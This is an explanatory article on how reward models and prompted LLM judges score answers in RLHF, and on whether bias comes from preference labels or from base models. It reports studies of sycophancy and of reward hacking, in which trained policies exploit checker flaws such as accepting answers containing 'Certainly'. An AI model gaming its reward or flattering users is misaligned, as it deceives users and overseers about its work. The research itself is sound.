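# Does skipping the trained reward model remove bias or hide where it comes from?

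## Two ways to score a model's answers during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes how a language model answers. The model writes answers, a separate scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard version, the scorer is a trained reward model, a network that developers have fitted to records of which answers people preferred. In a newer version, developers prompt an existing language model to grade each answer and use the grade as the reward. This avoids the labelling and fitting, and may also remove the biases of labellers and fitted networks. But those biases may remain inside a general-purpose model whose training data few outsiders have seen, where they are harder to spot and trace.

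### Pretraining, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning

Developers build a chat model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which a network processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base completed a half-sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of years in the Gregorian calendar.

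Instruction tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format by continuing the same next-token training on questions paired with good answers. Asked for the capital of France, a pretrained model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while an instruction-tuned model replies "Paris". A scorer or chat model usually starts from either a pretrained or an instruction-tuned model, and "base model" here means either one.

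In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The scorer gives the whole answer one number, the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with above-average rewards more probable. The scorer, whether a person or a program, only has to tell better answers from worse ones, so nobody has to write an ideal answer.

With nothing but the score to maximize, training can push the policy into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of its starting point. Training then maximizes

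average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons: the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also write out the policy that would maximize this quantity exactly:

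new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

In this formula, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the proportions unchanged, so a scorer's bias does harm only if it shifts some answers' rewards more than others'. If one answer gets a higher reward than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exp(gap / β), so even a slight gap has a large effect when β is small.

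### Fitting a reward model to human preferences

The usual method follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

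A record that someone preferred answer A to answer B is not yet a score. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, supplies the link. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r and that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The gap is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will pick A about 73 percent of the time. Fitting compares this prediction with what labellers did. If the labeller picked A, the loss is −log(0.73), or 0.31; if the labeller picked B, it is −log(0.27), or 1.31. Training nudges the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which widens gaps that the labels support and narrows or reverses the others.

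The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 0.73, and a reward model's score has no meaning on its own. The formula also allows only one score per answer. If half the labellers strongly favour A and the other half strongly favour B, the best fit is a gap of zero, the same as if no labeller had a preference. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so there was a good deal of disagreement to average away.

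The reward model is itself a language model, with the layer that predicts tokens replaced by one that outputs a single number, and it can carry over tendencies from its earlier training. Ouyang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. They fitted the reward model, froze it, and trained the policy against it on about 31,000 further prompts, which needed no labels because the reward model supplied the scores. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and fitting a new reward model to them.

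### Asking an existing model for the score

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) call the shortcut direct-RLAIF in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Their scorer is a queried judge, an existing model that is prompted but not trained for the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, they tell the model that it is an expert rater and ask for a score from 1 to 10, "with 1 being awful and 10 being a perfect SUMMARY". They then give it the post and the summary, and end the prompt with "SCORE:".

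The method does not simply take the number that the judge would write next. It looks at the probability the judge assigns to each of the ten possible scores, makes these probabilities sum to one, and takes the weighted mean:

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the mean is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. Many other summaries would also have 7 as their most likely score, but the mean preserves small differences between them, and the policy learns from those differences. Lee and colleagues then rescale the mean to the range from −1 to 1 and use the result as the reward. They do not specify how they rescale it, but if the rescaling is linear, 7.1 becomes 2 × (7.1 − 1) / 9 − 1, or about 0.36.

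Their judge was the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest Google model they used, and had not been trained with reinforcement learning. In the experiment on helpful dialogue, the policy's starting point was this same model. Human raters still judged the policies to have improved.

One motive for the method is cost, and another is avoiding what Lee and colleagues call staleness. A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before training. As the policy changes, its answers look less like those early ones, and the reward model's scores become less trustworthy. A queried judge cannot go stale in this sense because it never learned from the policy's early answers. This rules out one cause of bad scores on unfamiliar answers, but it doesn't show that the judge's scores were good to begin with.

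Training can amplify a small bias in the judge. Lee and colleagues weight the reward by 0.95 and the KL penalty by 0.05, so in the formula for the ideal policy, a reward gap between two summaries multiplies their odds by exp(19 × gap). Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 10 gives an extra half point to summaries with some irrelevant feature. After linear rescaling, the bonus is 0.11. Between two otherwise equal summaries, full optimization would multiply the odds of the one with the feature by about eight. Real training runs stop well short of full optimization, so this figure shows the direction of the effect and a rough upper limit on its size.

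Grading by prompt has since become common. Lambert reports that, as of late 2026, developers often give the judge a rubric (a checklist of criteria for one particular prompt) and train on the resulting grades in areas where no program can check the answer, such as scientific reasoning.

### Reward models trained on AI labels

A third method, between these two, replaces the human labellers with a language model and keeps everything else. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) is the early large-scale example. For each pair of answers, a language model received the conversation, a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and the options (A) and (B). Under one principle, the model had to choose the response that was less harmful and more like what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it gave to "(A)" and "(B)" became the label, so a pair might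 be recorded as 60 to 40 instead of a plain win. Anthropic combined about 183,000 of these comparisons on harmlessness with about 135,000 human ones on helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

When the labels come entirely from a model, as in the main experiments of Lee and colleagues, fitting a reward model to them is a form of distillation, in which a second network learns to imitate the judgments of the first. Some judgments can be lost or distorted in the process, which is one reason to query the labelling model directly. But fitting a reward model leaves a fixed set of labelled pairs that someone can later search, and direct querying does not.

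| | Reward model, human labels | Reward model, AI labels | Queried judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the judgments | People ranking answers | A language model choosing between two answers | A language model grading one answer |
| Fitting step | Yes | Yes | None |
| Scorer during training | The fitted network, frozen | The fitted network, frozen | The prompted model itself |
| Records a team can keep | Labels, instructions to labellers, weights of the scorer | Labels, labelling prompt, version of the labelling model, weights of the scorer | Scoring prompt, version of the judge, log of the scores |

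The bottom row covers provenance, which is the record of which data, people, models and instructions produced a given tendency of the reward. Keeping this record takes some care in every column. Lee and colleagues print their scoring prompts in full but warn that exact reproduction of their results is not guaranteed, because Google's public PaLM 2 models may change.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with the Bradley-Terry formula built into the policy's loss. DPO still uses the preference labels, so it keeps whatever bias they contain.

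### Two senses of bias

The word "bias" covers two things in this literature, and a scorer can have either without the other.

One kind of bias is a systematic error against a stated target. The prompt for Reddit summaries sets quality as the target, so if padding a summary with empty sentences raises its grade, the grade is wrong by the prompt's own standard. The other kind is a consistent preference on questions of value that have no agreed right answer. Lambert contrasts two replies to someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation: one tells them to practise and stop overthinking, and the other opens with sympathy. A scorer that always favours the sympathetic reply has this second kind of bias, but whether that is a mistake depends on what one wanted from the scorer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their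 labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" at large.

For errors against a target, it helps to write

score = target + systematic error + noise

Theorists use simpler versions of this sum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the reward as true utility plus a single error term. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) treats the reward for a given prompt as a rescaled true utility plus random noise. Systematic error is worth separating from noise because the two affect training very differently.

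Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by deliberately corrupting a reward. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer. Random errors (accepting 20 percent of wrong answers, or rejecting 50 percent of right ones) slowed the training but hardly changed the final accuracy. They then made the errors systematic. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to near zero, because the model began writing Python-like code with an arbitrary number as its output. In another run, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right number. The share of wrong answers it accepted (the false-positive rate) rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50, and progress stopped.

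This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. Researchers detect it by tracking both the proxy reward used in training and a gold reward that measures the intended quality better. In the arithmetic runs, the gold reward was the uncorrupted checker, which is about as good a gold standard as one can have. But the corrupted scorer was a simple program, so applying the result to reward models and queried judges assumes that their errors also follow patterns a policy can learn.

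That assumption affects what counts as noise. A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, and so does a fixed judge whose probabilities are read directly. "Noise" in their scores therefore has to mean errors too irregular for the policy to exploit, rather than variation when the same answer is scored again. Egashira and colleagues report a case that supports this reading, in which a systematic false-positive pattern that was practically impossible to exploit only delayed training, much as random flips did.

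Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias". If that is right, replacing people with a model reduces the kind of error that mostly takes time to deal with but increases the kind that can ruin a training run. But this is a practitioner's rule with no measurement behind it, and labels can only be "low-bias" relative to some target. Forty contractors may be nearly unbiased when judging whether a summary is accurate and still be heavily biased about how blunt a reply should be.

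The KL penalty offers some protection against errors in the reward, and Kwa and colleagues worked out its limits. If the error is independent of true quality and extreme errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), relaxing the penalty lets true quality grow without bound. If extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the starting model and being no better than it. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. A bounded reward, such as a judge's score between −1 and 1, rules out this failure. More ordinary hacking, such as stalling with "Certainly", can happen even when the reward is only 0 or 1.

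Some errors may be harmless. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that reward models are usually tested on how often they rank two answers correctly. This test counts every mistake as equally bad, but the effect of a mistake depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm. For example, a wrong score changes little if the policy will almost never produce that answer.

### Present, detectable, traceable

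Arguments about skipping the reward model often confuse three questions: whether the reward contains a bias, whether someone can detect it, and whether someone can trace it to a source. Auditability is how well a person with a stated level of access can detect a bias, trace it, and check a repair. Any claim about auditability has to include the level of access. A person who can only submit answers and read scores may find that padding raises the score but have no way to learn why, while the developer has the labels to examine.

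Even when a bias is visible and the labels are available, its source can remain a guess. Anthropic's earlier RLHF models often answered sensitive questions with stock replies such as "I can't answer that". *Constitutional AI* says this probably happened because Anthropic had asked its labellers to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal is harmless. Another possible cause it gives is that workers had to choose the more harmful response at each step of a conversation. Anthropic changed the instructions for its new comparison tests but kept training with the old labels, so it did not test either explanation directly.

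## What a trained reward model takes from its labellers and from its base model

The scores from a trained reward model can be biased by its preference labels or by the language model whose weights developers start from. The source matters because a developer who switches to a queried judge stops using labels collected for the task but still depends on a pretrained language model.

### Sycophancy in preference labels

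Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by endorsing a false belief they have stated. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in the labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the labeller's choice from a weighted sum of these features.

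The regression predicted 71.3 percent of choices correctly on pairs left out of its training data. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 percent, so 23 readable features predict these labellers' choices about as well as a large network does. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points, so the pull towards agreement was mild.

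A reward model can learn to favour answers that agree with the user because labellers like agreement, or because they don't notice that an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues tested the second possibility with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd-workers without internet access chose between a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception and an answer that corrected it and explained why. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 behaved similarly, and on the hardest misconceptions it gave the endorsing answer the higher score 45 percent of the time. The test was severe because the team had used a reward model to help pick each endorsing answer from 4,096 attempts, but training a policy also favours answers that a reward model scores highly.

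Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a tilt among labellers becomes a tilt in the reward. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. Comparisons within either group reveal nothing about how labellers trade agreement against correction, so only mixed pairs matter. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a labeller picks the agreeing answer. Then

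labeller tilt = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

When the labellers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and there is enough data, the fitted reward favours agreement on average if and only if this tilt is positive.

Averaging log-odds can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose that in nine mixed pairs out of ten, 60 percent of labellers pick the agreeing answer, and that in the tenth the agreeing answer is so absurd that only 1 percent do. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09. The fitted reward leans towards correction, even though labellers picked the agreeing answer 54 percent of the time. Someone who audits a dataset by tallying which kind of answer won could get the direction of the bias wrong.

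Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They wrote the user's mistaken belief into factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The experiments measured rewards, not labellers' choices, so only the theory links this result to the labellers. The theory assumes that the reward model can fit any pattern in the labels perfectly, so it excludes any influence from the base model.

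Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that developers who let the same person write prompts and label the answers will get more sycophantic rewards than developers who split the two jobs. The reasoning is that people who share a user's misconception will tend to pick the answer that repeats it, and the person most likely to share it is the one who wrote the prompt. This could happen even if no labeller likes flattery. The conjecture is untested, but a developer could easily check it if the records show who wrote each prompt and who labelled it.

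Labels are probably not the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and suggested that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning contribute. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only been pretrained and present in every model with any later training. These measurements are of chat models, not reward models. But developers often build reward models on instruction-tuned models, so a new reward model may start with tendencies from an earlier round of post-training.

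### Length, lists and jargon

Reward models also respond to features of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several that have nothing to do with whether an answer helps: its length, the number of paragraphs, bold type, exclamation marks, and how many words it repeats from the question.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to connect such preferences to the training labels. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data that pools several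 older datasets.

In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, that answer was labelled as better 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 percent of the time for lists. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

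Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training turns slight imbalances in the labels into strong preferences. Part of this follows from their method, which records which answer scored higher but not by how much. Suppose a reward model accurately fits the 54.4 percent figure by giving jargon a small bonus. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the bonus would be log(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with jargon would then always score higher, although labellers chose it only slightly more often than not. The margin does matter in reinforcement learning, but as long as the bonus is consistent, the policy can collect it in every answer.

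The comparison with people also has a weakness, because the judges of the rewritten pairs were not the people or processes that produced the training labels. Some of the gap between +0.36 and −0.12 may therefore reflect a difference in taste between two sets of judges, which is itself a provenance problem. The judges also favoured lists, so the reward models' preference for lists is an error only if the target was something other than what readers like.

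*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) notes that reward models trained directly on labels can reproduce the labels' undesirable tendencies without showing what drives them. To find those drivers with a regression, as Sharma and colleagues did, someone has to think of the features first. Their regression would have missed any feature that wasn't on its list of 23.

### Whose opinions the scores resemble

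If a reward model picks up its labellers' values, its scores should match some people's opinions more closely than others'. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this with seven open reward models and 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's American opinion surveys, which break down answers by 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle had the reward model score every answer option and converted the scores into shares that sum to one. The closer these were to the shares of a group that chose each option, the better the model's alignment with that group.

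How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on which model it was. But the seven models ranked the groups in similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders). Their rankings were most alike for income groups (0.91) and almost unrelated for citizenship groups (0.05). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views less well.

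Elle did not compare the scores with the labellers' own opinions, so the results do not show that labellers share the views of less-educated Southerners. The rankings could instead come from the way scores are converted into shares. When a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the conversion produces nearly equal shares. Any group whose members are spread evenly across the options will then look well represented, and any group whose members mostly agree will look badly represented. Reward models could therefore produce similar rankings without sharing any opinions. This would explain the poor match with people at the political extremes, but so would a lean towards moderate views.

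Elle also tried to steer the scores by adding a description of a particular group to the prompt, but this had very little effect. Sharma and colleagues had more success when they placed a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation, which led the Claude 2 reward model to pick less sycophantic answers. So a prompt can change how a trained reward model scores, but this may work only for some biases.

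The political results are harder to explain by labels alone. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that three open reward models all scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. Human preference data might explain that, but the study also trained reward models on true and false statements, after removing explicitly political content, and most of these leaned left too. The lean usually grew with model size. The study looked for possible causes in the truthfulness data and found little support for the ones it examined.

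A more recent study points towards the base model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models on pairs of sentences in which one continuation fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. Eleven of the models were DPO-trained policies, which yield a score indirectly. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, looked almost neutral overall only because its leanings on different topics cancelled out. The stereotypical continuation scored higher in about 51 percent of all pairs, but in about 64 percent of those on gender, 58 percent on occupations, 43 percent on race and 40 percent on religion.

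Ghazaryan and Dönmez then found that a reward model's base-model family predicted how well it avoided racial and religious stereotypes better than its rank on RewardBench did. RewardBench is a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Across all the models, those that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to avoid stereotypes more, with a rank correlation of 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion. But the correlation disappeared when they compared models only with others from the same family.

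This comparison is observational. Newer families tend to come with newer preference data and larger models, so differences between families may be due to the data or model size instead. The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. InternLM2-7B favoured the anti-stereotype in about 59 percent of pairs, but in only about 45 percent when the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text. Isolating the base model's contribution requires changing the base model and holding everything else fixed.

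### "Love" and "Freedom"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of the question so far. It begins with public reward models built on two families of open models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

Their method, exhaustive token search, works because a reward model will score any answer, however short. The researcher picks a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", submits each token in the model's vocabulary as a complete answer, and sorts the tokens by reward. The results don't depend on which answers a policy writes, and the top and bottom of the list are certain to be the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring one-token answers for that prompt.

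An earlier study by the same group compared two reward models that one developer had built with the same preference data, one on Gemma and one on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama version favoured variants of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how differently the models ranked tokens.

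The 2026 study measured the difference in values using a published psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency (achieving individual goals, as in "success" or "freedom") and communion (relationships with others, as in "love" or "family"). Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, rank 263 of its words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

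On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The reversal is a useful check, because a reward model that simply gave high scores to certain familiar words would rank them high on both sets of prompts.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the group averages lay about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time. The two families overlap a great deal, and the leaning is relative. When Christian and colleagues searched the tokens that both families share, the Gemma-based models' 10 best answers included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models lean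 towards agency, but their 10 best answers still included more communion words (3.67 on average) than agency words (2.33).

A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the result for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, so those differences may have little to do with what the models score as good or bad.

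Comparing these ten models cannot establish where the difference comes from, because in several cases their developers used different data and training methods. The models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### The same split in the base models

If the leaning comes from the base models, it should be there before any reward training. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as the next word after the same prompts. The instruction-tuned versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts, and so did the versions that had only been pretrained.

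The second finding is the important one because a leaning in the purely pretrained models cannot have come from preference training. Meta and Google train their instruction-tuned versions partly on preferences, so a leaning in those could come from an earlier set of labellers.

Christian and colleagues also expressed the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy to isolate the reward gives

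implicit reward = β × log(π2 / π1) + a constant for the prompt

where π1 is the probability that the first model gives to an answer and π2 is the probability that the second model gives to it. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, this is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. Nobody trained Llama that way, but the formula makes it possible to run the same token search on two ordinary language models and find the tokens on which they differ most.

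The raw ratio can give a huge implicit reward to a token that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. Christian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. The junk token's score then drops to almost nothing, while a word that goes from a probability of 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.4 × log(3), or about 0.44. To test the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, those words were the ten highest-scoring tokens.

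They then compared the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a piece of formatting code. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. The implicit reward is calculated from the same probabilities as the noun test, so it isn't independent confirmation. But nobody chose the words in advance, and agency and communion still turned up at opposite ends of the ranking. This suggests that, at least for this prompt, the contrast between them is more than a minor one that happened to have a dictionary.

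### How far preference data can shift it

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the same two instruction-tuned models, which are close in size, using identical data and settings for both. One set of runs used the roughly 77,000 preference pairs in Skywork. Another used subsets of Unified Feedback, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and ran the token search on the copies.

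In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies. The ranks of agency and communion words had settled by about a third of the way through training, and the remaining gap persisted to the end. Scores for individual words changed as one would expect if the labels were making the two models more alike. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "marriages" and "families" and fell for "accuracy".

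More data helped reduce the gap between Gemma and Llama, and it mattered little which collection the data came from. Christian and colleagues estimate that reducing the gap took about 100,000 pairs or more.

That threshold does not carry over to other base models. In an exploratory extension, the team trained reward models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and these leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during training on Skywork, and it remained after 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback.

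Another team's series, Generalizable Reward Models, had the largest training set in the comparison, with more than 630,000 pairs. Its Llama and Gemma versions still differed strikingly on agency and communion. However, the series uses a regularizer, an extra term in the training loss, to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and this may preserve the base model's leanings too. That seriously confounds the result as evidence that no realistic amount of labelling will remove the leaning. Christian and colleagues point this out and say that separating the regularizer's effect from the base model's own influence would take more targeted experiments.

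The study's own runs may also understate how much labels can influence the reward model. They used low-rank adaptation, a common way to save memory that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This might leave more of the base model intact than full fine-tuning would, but the study did not compare the two.

The evidence has other limits. Scores for single words are limited evidence of how a reward model grades paragraphs, which is its usual task. The earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers, which is encouraging but preliminary. Most of the work concerns two model families and one pair of values, and training may reduce other leanings faster or slower. Christian and colleagues also did not train a policy against any of these reward models, so the effect on a finished chatbot is an inference. The inference is reasonable because a policy moves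 towards whatever scores highest, but a half-page answer about careers or relationships contains much more that could affect its score than a single word such as "Freedom" or "Love".

If the inference holds, the KL penalty offers little protection against the reward model's leaning. When the policy and the reward model come from the same family, as they often do, the policy's starting model has the same leaning. The policy then gets the leaning from both its starting model and the reward, and the penalty preserves it by keeping the policy close to the starting model.

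### Identical labels, different reward models

An older experiment best explains why the base model matters even when training fits the labels well. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, a small language model, from scratch five times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which documents each run drew from a large collection of web text. The team then fitted each model to the same preference data five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task at each of three model sizes.

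The 25 reward models were nearly equally accurate on new pairs of the same kind as the training data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they agreed with the labels on summaries 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For helpful dialogue, the average was 69.2 percent and the standard deviation 0.6 points.

The reward models disagreed once Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select answers. The simplest selection method is best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other reward models gave the chosen answer a lower score, and the drop was considerably larger for those with a different pretraining seed than for those with the same one. With 16 answers to choose from, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time. Reinforcement learning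 widened the disagreement further, again mostly between reward models with different pretraining seeds.

This happens because many different scoring rules fit the labels equally well. Suppose that in every labelled pair the more accurate answer is also the longer one. A rule that rewards accuracy and a rule that rewards length will then both fit perfectly, and no test on similar pairs will tell them apart. They differ only on answers that are long and wrong, or short and right, and a policy under training may well start to produce such answers. When several rules fit the labels, something else determines which one the reward model learns, and in this experiment it was largely the state of the network after pretraining.

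This makes the results on Llama and Gemma less surprising. Preference datasets contain few pairs that test whether "Freedom" is a better answer than "Love", so training can leave the base model's ordering mostly unchanged. It also fits what Ghazaryan and Dönmez found using sentences that differ only in a pronoun. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher about 73 percent of the time, while INF-ORM-70B, which is also built on Llama 3.1 and whose preference data derive from Skywork's, showed no clear preference. Two of the other models they examined in detail favoured the female version. They suggest that this bias is largely an accident of individual training runs.

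But the seed experiment does not show that the content of the pretraining text caused a value leaning. Each of the five T5 models was trained on a different part of the same collection, but no part had systematically more about freedom or less about family, so the models' disagreements came from chance. Llama and Gemma, which Christian and colleagues compared, do differ systematically, but in many ways at once, including training text, architecture and vocabulary. Their study traces the leaning to the pretrained model but does not show which part of pretraining caused it. To show that the text was responsible, someone would have to pretrain two models that differ only in their training text, fit both to the same labels, and compare the scores.

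Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether combining several reward models would cancel out their individual errors, and found that it helped. At the largest size, the summaries a single reward model picked beat the starting policy's 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models that shared a pretraining seed raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90 percent.

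Averaging did not correct errors that the members shared. After reinforcement learning on the helpfulness data, about half of the policy's answers were in list format, both with the combined reward and with three of its five members used alone. Counting lists in the preference data would not have predicted this, because only about 8 percent of answers there had that format, and it was equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The preference for lists might have come from a subtler pattern in the labels or from the web text that all five models had learned from. Comparing the models cannot show which, because they shared both sources.

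## What a queried model brings to the reward

A queried judge comes with all of its earlier training. Pretraining gives it knowledge of language and the world, but also leanings, such as those towards "Freedom" or "Love" that Christian and colleagues found in purely pretrained models. Instruction tuning trains it on example answers that someone wrote or selected. The makers of most current chat models then train them on preferences from people, other models or both. A developer who queries the finished model adds only the scoring prompt.

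So human labels often still shape the reward, but another company collected them earlier, to build a good assistant rather than a good grader. A developer who queries a commercial model usually can't search those labels for the source of a bias, because most makers do not disclose their training data, as Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preference Leakage*.

The PaLM 2 judge that Lee and colleagues used is a partial exception. It had not been through reinforcement learning, so it probably picked up little of any earlier labellers' preferences. That may not be true of the judges in current experiments, which are mostly fully trained assistants. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

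*Beyond the Surface* (2025) provides some direct evidence that this later training matters. It found that a judge's post-training data influences how strongly it favours its own answers. Preferences can also enter during pretraining. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a method in which a finished model picks the better continuations, based on quality, safety and factuality, while another model is still being pretrained. If that practice spreads, "purely pretrained" will no longer mean that preference labels had no influence on a model.

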